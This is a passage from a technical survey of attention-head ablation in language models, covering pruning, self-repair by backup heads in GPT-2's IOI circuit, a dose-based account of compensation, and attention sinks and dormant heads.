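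Removing five random heads caused only a small loss, so chance is unlikely to explain a 40-point drop on GSM8K. On seven other benchmarks, removing random heads lowered scores by at most 3 points. But Bair and colleagues didn't match the random heads by layer, and the loss on GSM8K varied a lot between draws, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points.

The list of five heads is less reliable than their total effect. With 100 evaluations, the method found, on average, only one of the two most damaging heads from the one-at-a-time test, and a third of the top five. Two heads, in layers 15 and 16, account for 35 points of the loss on GSM8K, and the remaining three vary from run to run.

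Some heads, called universal heads, matter for nearly every task. Removing one in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on the general benchmarks. The model began to repeat itself, and on one coding benchmark it wrote only strings of backticks. Bair and colleagues excluded universal heads from the task-specific lists, which partly explains why removing the task-specific heads did little damage to general benchmarks. They also used zero ablation, which can exaggerate a head's importance.

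The task-specific heads are necessary but not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, Bair and colleagues kept those heads and removed most of the others, and the model did poorly. If ablating a set of heads destroys the model's ability to do mathematics, the model therefore needs those heads for mathematics, but much of the computation happens elsewhere.

### Why most heads are expendable only one at a time

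Michel and colleagues removed encoder heads in order of their gradient scores, and with a fifth of the heads left, BLEU had fallen to around 30, about 6 points below the intact model. Adding up the effects they measured from removing each of the 96 heads alone would instead predict that removing every encoder head raises BLEU by about 2.6 points.

Ablating a single head measures what it adds when all the others are present. If three heads supply the same fact and one copy is enough, removing any one of them doesn't affect performance, but removing all three severely damages it. A head that is the only source of something the model relies on gets a high score. A network can therefore have many heads that score near zero and a few that score very high, even if most of the low-scoring heads contribute. Self-repair lowers single-head scores further.

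This unevenness develops during training. Michel and colleagues pruned a smaller German-English model after each pass through its training data. After the first two passes, the damage was proportional to the number of heads removed. From the tenth pass onwards, they could remove up to 40 percent of the heads and keep 85 to 90 percent of the BLEU score. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) mathematically solved a simplified one-layer model. Its heads all first learn the same average signal, then specialize one after another.

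*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) gives a reason why a network might have more heads than it seems to need. Adler studied how many relations between tokens the queries and keys of one layer can store. Relations that share dimensions interfere, and dividing a fixed number of dimensions among many small heads reduces the interference. A layer with spare capacity would have many heads that matter little, and storing an important relation in several heads would reduce noise. This explanation is consistent with the pruning results, but Adler derived it from an idealized layer and small experiments, and did not examine redundant heads in a large language model.

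The regression on random groups can miss heads that duplicate each other. If heads 2 and 5 in the six-head example were duplicates, both would score zero, because no evaluation removes them together and accuracy would stay at 80 percent in all four. For GSM8K, Bair and colleagues removed about 2 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's heads in each of 100 evaluations, so each head was removed in about two evaluations. The chance that a given pair was ever removed together is only about 4 percent.

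Additivity also fails when accuracy can fall no further. Removing either of two universal heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowers GSM8K accuracy from 78.5 percent to about 1 percent, so an evaluation that removes one of them gives almost no information about the other 20 or so heads it removes. The regression still works because it only has to find a few heads with large separate effects, but a low regression score is weak evidence that a head is unimportant.

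ProxySPEX, a related method, also estimates interactions between heads, but it needs more evaluations. Bair and colleagues ran it with 500 evaluations on only the 96 heads in three layers. Removing the five heads it found lowered GSM8K accuracy by 41.9 points, compared with 41.1 points for their own method, which used 300 evaluations on the whole model.

### Pruning by measured loss on reasoning problems

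Engineers who compress models often rank weights by size or, as in Wanda, by size multiplied by the typical strength of the weight's input. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) rank weights partly by ablation. They mask each head in turn and measure how much the loss rises on several hundred reasoning problems. To limit the influence of a few extreme examples, they split the problems into three or five subsets and take the median. They rescale the results to an importance $I_h$ between 1 and 10, score each weight as $|W_{ij}|\cdot I_h$, and delete the weights with the lowest scores.

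In both models they studied, fewer than 20 percent of heads had high scores. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets 79.5 percent on GSM8K and 81.1 percent on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. After pruning, it scored:

| Weights removed | GSM8K, Wanda | GSM8K, head scores | ARC, Wanda | ARC, head scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.5 | 71.5 | 68.7 | 74.2 |
| 20% | 72.1 | 65.4 | 43.9 | 70.8 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 30.1 |

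The head scores seem to help on science questions, but the results are erratic. When pruned with Wanda, the model scored 12.6 points higher on GSM8K with 20 percent of its weights removed than with 10 percent removed, so differences of that size may not mean much. On Mistral-7B, the two methods were within 1.5 points of each other at both 10 and 20 percent. The comparison is also only partly about heads, because most of the weights are in the MLPs, and Sheth and colleagues gave each MLP the average importance of the heads in its layer. They blame this for the collapse at 50 percent.

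Sheth and colleagues prune individual weights rather than whole heads because, in their tests, performance fell sharply once they had removed a few important heads by mistake. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating a single head lowered GSM8K accuracy from 60.4 to 2.6 percent in one model, and from 68.8 to 1.4 percent in a larger one with 7 billion parameters. For comparison, the researchers ablated three random early-layer heads in each model, one at a time. This made little difference in the smaller model, but in the larger one, ablating one of the three lowered accuracy by 45 points. The researchers draw no conclusion about the head they had singled out, because they compared it with so few random heads and didn't check whether the model still wrote its answers in the expected format.

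## When the rest of the network makes up for a removed head

A head can add a lot to the right answer's logit and still get a low ablation score, because later components can offset part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this self-repair as the difference between two changes that follow an ablation:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

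Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, estimated by direct logit attribution. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Replacing its output with one from unrelated text removes nearly all of that, so $\Delta\text{DE}$ is about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60 percent of the head's direct effect.

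This measure of self-repair is a net figure. In the earlier example with heads A and B and an MLP M, A's direct effect was 2, and removing A lowered the logit difference by 1.5, so self-repair was 0.5. That 0.5 combines a rise of 1.5 in M's contribution with a fall of 1 in B's, which depended on A. A head can therefore show little self-repair even when a later component makes up for most of its direct effect. If removing a helpful head lowers the logit difference by more than the head's direct effect, self-repair is negative, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage.

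### Where the compensation comes from in the IOI task

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, set the outputs of GPT-2 small's three name movers to zero. The average logit difference on their IOI prompts fell from 2.57 to 2.29, a loss of only 0.28. They also report the direct contributions of three groups of heads before and after. The row for everything else is the remainder, and rounding makes some columns miss their totals by 0.01:

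| Contribution to the logit difference | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Everything else, such as MLPs | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Total | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

Self-repair is therefore 2.24, or 89 percent of what the name movers had contributed. The backup name movers supply about half of it, and the remaining heads, including the negative name movers, supply the rest. Wang and colleagues gave the name "backup" to the eight heads with the strongest direct influence after the knockout, so they didn't intend the list to include every head that compensates.

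Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact run, so that the backups could not respond. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. That is about half of the 1.11 that the backups had gained, perhaps because still later components also offset part of this loss.

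The backups seem to be active even before the knockout. Wang and colleagues found that four of them behave much like name movers in the intact model. Of the others, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly attends to and copies the repeated name, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. Head 10.6, for example, gives the correct name an attention weight of 0.29 in the intact model but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. After the knockout it adds 0.21.

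Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout had caused this, since it randomly disables components during training, which favors networks that have substitutes for them. A later experiment found the same effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

### From whole layers to single heads

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied a Chinchilla language model from DeepMind, with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer at the last position with its output on other prompts, then compared every later layer's direct effect before and after the replacement.

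In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18. The direct effect of attention layer 20 grew, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Late MLPs, which had lowered the logit of the predicted token in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The compensation was nearly proportional to the loss. At layer 23, a linear fit to the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance in compensation. Nearly all of the response at that depth came from MLPs. Ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so later layers had little direct contribution to restore.

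McGrath and colleagues distinguish two ways an ablation can look harmless. In erasure, one component adds 2 to a logit and a later one responds by adding −2, so the net contribution is 0 whether or not the first component is there. In self-repair, in their narrower sense of the term, the later component adds nothing while the first is present and adds 2 when it is gone, so the net contribution is 2 either way. Rushing and Nanda's formula gives 2 in both cases, although erasure doesn't repair anything.

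Removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text, so Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text in several model families. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens from its training data. They measured each head on the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Removing many of the heads in later layers changed the output by less than their direct effect.

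Compensation varied widely around these averages. On some tokens the rest of the network barely compensated for a removed head, while on others it compensated by more than the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head raised the right token's logit. Some heads with large direct effects showed no clear relation between those effects and how much removing them hurt the model's predictions. Rushing and Nanda also noticed, without testing it systematically, that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have self-repair. They concluded that no single clear mechanism is likely to explain self-repair, and identified two that contribute.

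### Rescaling by the final normalization

The simplest mechanism involves no later head or MLP at all. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the final normalization's divisor drops from $S$ to $S'$ and every remaining contribution gets larger. For a head whose output goes only to the final residual stream, the change in the right token's logit is:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

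Suppose the right token's logit is 15 above the average logit, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and losing the head subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit falls by 0.21, so a 2 percent change in the divisor is enough to produce the self-repair in the opening example.

In Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP in each layer run in parallel, so only normalization can compensate for removing a head in the last layer. For one such head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda again looked at the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalization divisor shrank on 91 percent of these tokens under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and 100 percent under zero ablation. Zeroing another last-layer head often raised the correct token's logit even where that head had contributed positively to it.

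Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They treat the number as a rough indication. They capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to limit extreme values, but this can produce a positive average from noise. If rescaling restored 40 percent of the effect on half the tokens and took away 40 percent on the other half, the true average would be zero, but the capped average would be 20 percent. They also chose tokens where the head strongly favored the right answer. Other components probably favored it too on those tokens, which makes the stream shrink more when the head is removed.

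Rescaling matters much less for a logit difference, because it can only multiply the difference that is left. In the IOI experiment, subtracting the name movers' 2.52 from 2.57 leaves 0.05, and no plausible change in the divisor would raise that to 2.29. When Gong and colleagues fixed all the divisors at their values from the intact run, the backups kept about 80 percent of their growth in importance, which confirmed that normalization isn't the main cause there.

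### Neurons that stop erasing

MLP neurons can cancel part of a head's output, as six later heads did in the four-layer model described earlier. Removing the head also removes this cancellation, an effect Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure.

They traced the effect to single neurons by ablating a head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M. On the tokens where that MLP compensated most, they found the neuron whose contribution had risen most. This neuron usually had a negative direct effect on the right token in the intact model and a less negative one after the ablation, even though the MLP's total direct effect was nearly always positive.

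A few neurons can account for much of the compensation. Each MLP layer in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet in over 40 percent of cases a single neuron made up for at least 10 percent of a late head's direct effect. The neurons that compensate vary with the text, however. In the Pythia experiment, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16 percent of tokens.

Picking the neurons after seeing how they changed makes the effect look more concentrated than it is. If thousands of neurons shifted slightly at random, the ten largest increases would still add up to a sizeable amount. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40 percent of the neurons make small changes that largely cancel, so the few large changes are only part of what the MLP does.

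### Copy suppression

Attention heads can relax in the same way. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. For the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier layers already favor repeating "love". Head 10.7 then attends back to "love" in the prompt and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The head works in this order:

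1. Earlier components raise the logit of a token that already occurs in the text.
2. That prediction enters the head's query, so the head attends to the earlier occurrence.
3. The head's OV part writes against that token.

The weights support this account. For every token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that token. In 85 percent of cases, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. When they gave the head a query predicting one token, the key that matched best was that token's own in 96 percent of cases. They then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, and it kept 77 percent of its effect on the model's predictions on web text.

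On ordinary text this lowers the model's loss, because repeating a word is often wrong. In the IOI task, repeating "Mary" is right, so the head hurts. Removing name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so head 10.7 attends less to "Mary" and suppresses it less. To measure how much this matters, McDougall and colleagues compared each later component's direct contribution before and after the ablation. If $x_c$ and $y_c$ are component $c$'s contributions before and after, its share of the self-repair is:

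$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

The two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39 percent. When the name movers are removed, these heads increase the logit difference by suppressing less. Backup name movers also increase it, but by copying more. They attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied, so when the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to that name more and raise its logit.

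McDougall and colleagues expected both kinds of head to respond mainly to the direction in the residual stream that scores the predicted name, but in their tests that direction had little effect on self-repair. The heads must also use some other signal, so the account is incomplete. The researchers also found copy-suppressing heads in larger models, but they were weaker, and the IOI mechanism did not carry over.

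Rushing and Nanda speculate that iterative inference explains the backup heads. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the prediction, and many layers reduce its remaining error. If an early head completes a task, later heads that could also do it don't need to repeat it. Consistent with this, the backup name movers move names on other kinds of text. They also began to do so on IOI prompts when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream from the earlier point where the name movers read it.

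Another experiment tripled a head's output and added it to the stream that head reads. This reduced the direct effect of one GPT-2 medium head, as expected if its output marks the task as done. But the direct effect increased for other heads, so the hypothesis fits only some heads.

### The dose account

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair has a single explanation. Some later components already counteract the signal in the intact model, and they counteract it less when an ablation weakens it. In their view, nothing new switches on after the ablation.

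An ordinary ablation can't test this because it compares only two states. A component that switches on below some threshold and one that responds in proportion both contribute more after the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model they identified a core of one or two MLP neurons that strongly affect the verdict. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement removed 53 to 57 percent of the total effect on the verdict.

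Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. With the midpoint $m = \frac{1}{2}(a(x)+a(x'))$ and the contrast $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$, any replacement value $v$ corresponds to a dose:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on the partner, and 0 is the midpoint, which favors neither verdict. Suppose the activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. For the true statement, $m$ is 3 and $\Delta$ is −4, so zero ablation gives a dose of −1.5. This removes the evidence for "true" and also inserts more evidence for "false" than the false statement provides. For the false statement, $\Delta$ is 4 and zero ablation gives a dose of +1.5, which strengthens the right verdict.

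The dose also depends on how far apart the two activations are. If they are 3.2 and 2.8, zeroing the neuron on the true statement gives a dose of −15. Mean ablation is closer to neutral on average, but it can also give an extreme dose when the two activations are close. The same ablation can therefore give very different doses on different prompts, which could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw.

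To measure a later component $r$ at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues first set the core to that dose. They then replaced $r$'s activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core has the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the margin for the right verdict fell. They call this fall $E_r$. It is positive if the component supports the right verdict at that dose and negative if it opposes it. Their law is a straight line:

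$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ is the component's response to the core's signal, and $\text{own}_r$ is what the component contributes when that signal is neutral. If $\text{own}_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −1.5, the component contributes −1 in the intact model (against the verdict), 0.5 at a dose of 0, and 2 at a dose of −1. Ahmad and colleagues call components with a negative slope counterweights and those with a positive slope relays.

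The researchers tested 81 later "directions", which are mostly single MLP neurons but also include parts of attention heads' outputs. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 acted as counterweights and 16 as relays. The researchers fitted lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance, depending on the model. Below −1 the response leveled off, so they limit their claim of a linear relationship to doses between −1 and 1.

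The figure of 68 out of 81 mainly shows that these components respond to the core. The evidence for a straight line is the prediction at the two intermediate doses. This evidence counts against a sharp switch, but Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves could pass the same test.

### One law or one mechanism?

Other experiments also suggest a gradual response. Gong and colleagues weakened GPT-2 small's name movers in four equal steps instead of removing them at once. The backups' outputs grew almost evenly, to 1.04, 1.08, 1.11 and 1.15 times their original size. In the Chinchilla model, compensation at the middle layers was roughly proportional to the loss.

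In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that layers can oppose each other even when nothing is ablated. In five of the seven model families they studied, each layer's output tends to point partly against the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they scaled the earlier layer's output up or down, the opposition changed almost linearly. When they removed that output entirely, the next layer in some cases not only stopped opposing it but wrote in the same direction. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, yet its name movers are one of the best-documented cases of self-repair, so correction between neighboring layers can't be the general cause of self-repair.

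The IOI backups also show that a head with a negative slope doesn't necessarily push against the right name. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten IOI heads that their intervention could reach, and seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. But as a group, the eight backup name movers already add 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model. Their contribution rises as the name movers' signal weakens, which is enough to produce a negative slope. Head 10.7 does push against the right name. The law describes both cases with the same kind of line, although the backups respond by copying more and head 10.7 by suppressing less.

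A straight line shows the size of a response but doesn't identify the computation that produces it. Changed attention and less active erasure neurons can both produce a straight line, and almost any smooth response looks straight over a short enough range. Ahmad and colleagues have good evidence that much of what looks like repair triggered by the ablation is a response that was already there. Their results don't show that it always comes from the same mechanism, so Rushing and Nanda's doubt about a single mechanistic explanation still stands.

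The disagreement about normalization is smaller than it seems, because the two figures come from different measurements and can both be right. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked to rescaling, while Rushing and Nanda's figure is about 30 percent of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda measured the logit of one token, which is often large, so a small percentage change in it matters. Ahmad and colleagues measured a difference between the logits of "true" and "false" words, which is usually smaller. They also replaced the core's activations with other natural values, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream the way removing a head often does.

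So far, the evidence for the dose account comes from the IOI heads and one true-or-false task with the answer read at a single position. Ahmad and colleagues selected the directions because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays doesn't apply to components in general. Measuring a dose also requires pairs of prompts with opposite answers, which are hard to construct for open-ended text.

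### Finding backups by removing heads in two stages

If a head becomes important only after others are gone, an experimenter has to remove the others to find it. Gong and colleagues built a method on this idea, conditional co-ablation. The analyst first chooses a primary set $\mathcal{S}$, such as the three name movers. The method ablates every other head $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once with the primary set already removed, and scores the head by how much its effect grows:

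$$\text{score}_u = \mathcal{E}\big(z_{\mathcal{S}} - z_{\mathcal{S}\cup\{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_{\varnothing} - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

Here $z_M$ is the vector of logits after ablating the set $M$, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits by its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. The score can therefore be computed without knowing the right answer. A head that is equally important in both conditions scores zero, even if it is very important.

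Gong and colleagues prove that some scores from the intact model can't do this job. Their proof uses a model with the logits:

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1-q)\,b\big]\,w$$

The number $q$ is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 once it is removed. The backup's activation $b$ is 1 unless someone ablates the backup, and $w$ is a fixed change in the logits. Another head also has an activation of 1 but doesn't appear in the formula, so it never affects the logits. While $q$ is 1, the model multiplies $b$ by zero, so removing the backup changes nothing and the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero, just as for the irrelevant head. Any score based only on a head's activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone is therefore the same for both heads. Once the primary set is gone, removing the backup takes all of $w$ out of the logits, while removing the other head still changes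 nothing.

The proof doesn't cover where a head attends or which heads are active together. Both can be measured in an intact model, and both were informative on the real IOI task. Real backup heads also aren't perfectly dormant, since they contribute 0.57 in the intact model.

### Interactions between heads

The reason for removing the whole primary set at once is that heads can interact in groups. For two heads, the interaction term is the damage from removing both minus the damage from removing each alone:

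$$I_{\{u,s\}} = \delta_{\{u,s\}} - \delta_u - \delta_s$$

The term for three heads is the joint damage minus the three single effects and the three pair terms. In the earlier case, three heads P, Q and B supply the same fact, and one copy is enough. Removing one or two of them does no damage, so every single effect and pair term is zero, and the term for all three equals the whole joint damage. Testing B together with P, and then with Q, would therefore not show that B matters, but testing B after removing both P and Q would.

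Gong and colleagues prove that removing the primary set changes a head's effect on the logits by the sum of all its interaction terms with members of that set. The method gets this sum without calculating each term. For GPT-2 small's 141 remaining heads, it needs 283 forward passes beyond the intact run, whereas measuring only the pair terms would need 567. The method doesn't identify which interactions make up the sum, and positive and negative terms can cancel.

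### How well the method works

Gong and colleagues tested whether various scores rank the eight documented backup heads above GPT-2 small's other heads. They report AUC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Their gradient score is a version of AtP\*, the corrected form of attribution patching described earlier.

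| Score | Uses the primary set | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head alone | No | 0.603 |
| Gradient score in the intact model | No | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head after the primary set | Yes | 0.758 |
| Growth in the gradient score | Yes | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Yes | 0.941 |

The main comparison, 0.941 against 0.665, is uneven because only one of the two methods is given the heads to remove first. The methods in the last three rows all have that information, and their scores show that most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. The choice of importance measure hardly matters. Even with an AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were documented backups, and about six of the top 20.

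The test is also partly circular, since Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the same three name movers and looking for heads that became more influential. To address this, Gong and colleagues made a second list without removing any heads, choosing those that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little in the intact model. The method's AUC for these five heads was 0.983. However, a simple measure of how strongly each head's activity varies with that of the name movers reached 0.955 on this list and 0.93 on the original one, using only the intact model. Scoring heads by their attention to the right name, which requires knowing the task, gave an AUC of 0.96 for the original backups.

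A stronger reason to use the method is that it tests causes. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight highest-scoring heads at the outputs they had in the intact model, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90. Holding eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a lot of variation. Holding the documented backups lowered it by only 0.57, which fits the earlier finding that about half of the compensation comes from other heads.

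Evidence from other settings is weaker. Across twelve tests on four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, the score correlated positively with measured compensation in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the researchers used the method to extend circuits for copying repeated sequences. The heads they selected with it outperformed random heads in all eight, but outperformed the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

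All of this depends on the primary set, which the analyst has to supply. When Gong and colleagues replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC for finding the backups fell to about 0.40, worse than guessing. Adding one unrelated head to the right set lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. For the IOI task, a published circuit provided the set. In a new model, ablating heads one at a time is a poor way to choose the set, because self-repair can hide heads that belong in it. Late heads with large direct logit attributions are a better first guess, since that measurement doesn't trigger compensation by the rest of the network.

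## Heads that add almost nothing

Removing a head that contributes a lot can do little damage if backup heads compensate, but many other heads get low ablation scores because they write almost nothing to the residual stream. Most of these heads attend mainly to the first token, which in many models is a special marker that begins every text. Researchers call a position like this an attention sink, meaning that it receives much of the attention but contributes little content.

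### How a head switches off

Suppose the sink's value vector is zero. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, rewrite the head's average of values as:

$$o_t = (1-\alpha_{t,\text{sink}})\sum_{j\neq\text{sink}}\tilde\alpha_{t,j}\,v_j, \qquad \tilde\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\alpha_{t,j}}{1-\alpha_{t,\text{sink}}}$$

The weights $\tilde\alpha$ are the ones the head would use without the sink. The sink therefore multiplies the output by one minus the sink weight, which shrinks it without changing its direction.

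In the three-dimensional model from earlier, head A gave the three tokens weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and added 2.1 to the logit difference. We can put a marker with a value of zero and a score of 5.25 in front of them. The exponential of its score is 190, compared with a total of 10 for the other three tokens, so the marker gets a weight of 0.95. The other weights shrink to 0.04, 0.005 and 0.005, which reduces the average value from 0.7 to 0.035 and the head's contribution from 2.1 to 0.105.

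This works only because the marker's value is zero. With a value of 0.5, the average would be 0.475 + 0.035 = 0.51, and the head would still write a sizeable vector. Fu and colleagues found that the first token's values in trained models are so small that setting them to zero made a negligible difference to performance.

Not every sink has a small value. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* found two kinds in image models. Some sinks had values near zero, and zeroing those values barely changed the model's final representations. Others had values of ordinary length, so the heads that attended to them added nearly the same vector at every position. Zeroing these values changed the representations substantially, but replacing them with the sink values from another image changed them much less. The added vector was therefore mostly constant, like the constant head outputs that make zero ablation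 look more damaging than mean ablation. In a language model that begins every text with the same marker, the marker's value is always the same because the first position can attend only to itself.

The same restriction helps a model recognize the first position. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happens in Llama models. Attention at the first position returns a single value vector, while attention at later positions averages many different vectors, which makes the result shorter. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with the marker removed, the average length of the attention output was 0.87 at the first position and 0.59 at position 64. Within two layers, the MLPs amplify this difference into a very long vector that points in nearly the same direction whatever the text, so later heads can easily find the first position.

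### Why some tasks need a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that for at least one kind of task the model needs a sink, so the sink isn't just an accident of training. Each sequence in the task contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the token vectors so far except the first. At every other position, it must output zero.

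A single softmax head that solves this task almost perfectly must put nearly all its weight on the first token whenever there is no trigger. This weight provably gets arbitrarily close to 1 as the allowed error shrinks. Suppose the head instead put a fixed share of its weight on ordinary tokens away from the trigger. Its output there must still be close to zero, and the values can't cancel in every sequence, so the head would have to map many ordinary tokens to values near zero. Because it uses the same values at the trigger, it couldn't tell those tokens apart there and so couldn't output their average.

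ReLU attention, which replaces the softmax with $\max(0, z)$ and doesn't force the weights to sum to one, can solve the task with no weight on the first token. So the sink depends on the softmax as well as the task. For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proved only that a sink must appear in at least one layer at some position. The proofs also assume one head per layer, whereas heads in a real layer could cancel each other's outputs. In trained models with four layers of four heads, most heads formed strong sinks but at least one did not.

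Some heads in large models behave as if they had such a trigger. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) describes one in Llama 2-7B, head 25 of layer 16, counting from 0. It attends to many positions on code from GitHub, but almost entirely to the first token on prose from Wikipedia. Ran-Milo describes a head in Gemma 7B that becomes active at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. An experimenter who ablated the Llama 2 head only on Wikipedia text would see almost no effect and could wrongly conclude that the model never uses it.

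### Collapsed, dormant and redundant heads

A head with a low ablation score may be collapsed, dormant or redundant. A collapsed head rests on a sink for nearly all inputs. (This has nothing to do with the rank collapse described earlier.) A dormant head rests on a sink for the inputs at hand but is active on others. A redundant head does contribute, but other components can supply the same thing. The table shows how made-up heads of each kind might score on four measurements:

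| Measurement | Text | Collapsed | Dormant on prose | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the first token | Prose | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| | Code | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Output length, as a share of the layer's average | Prose | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| | Code | 0.04 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Rise in loss when ablated alone | Prose | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Code | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Further rise in loss when ablated after its likely backups | Prose | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
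| | Code | 0 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Ablating heads one at a time on prose shows no effect for any of the three. Measuring output length separates the redundant head from the other two, but telling the dormant head from the collapsed one requires a second kind of text. No set of texts can prove that a head has collapsed, because the head might be active on something the experimenter didn't try. The test with backups also depends on choosing the right backups, so the previous section's two-stage removal method is useful here. A head whose output no later component uses would appear active when measured by output length but have no effect in any ablation.

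Output length is the more reliable of the two measurements that need no ablation. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of scoring heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. For each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they zeroed the heads whose scores suggested inactivity and checked whether accuracy fell. The best score overall was the average length of a head's output divided by the average for its layer. It ranked first in eight models and among the top three in 13.

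On average, more than 12 percent of heads could be zeroed while accuracy stayed within 1 percent of the original. A score based only on attention to the first token missed more than 7 percent of the inactive heads. For example, it can't detect an inactive head that spreads its attention over several tokens with small values.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the heads anew for every input, so the 12 percent includes dormant heads as well as collapsed ones and doesn't mean that an engineer could delete an eighth of the heads. They also measured the length of each head's output vector before the output projection, which can still stretch or shrink the vector before it reaches the residual stream.

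### Pruning heads by their sink scores

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, gave each head a sink score, its average attention weight on the first token while the model answered MMLU questions. When they ablated heads one at a time, removing those with high scores had almost no effect on accuracy. Removing heads with low scores had more varied effects, including some large drops. High scores were most common in the deeper layers.

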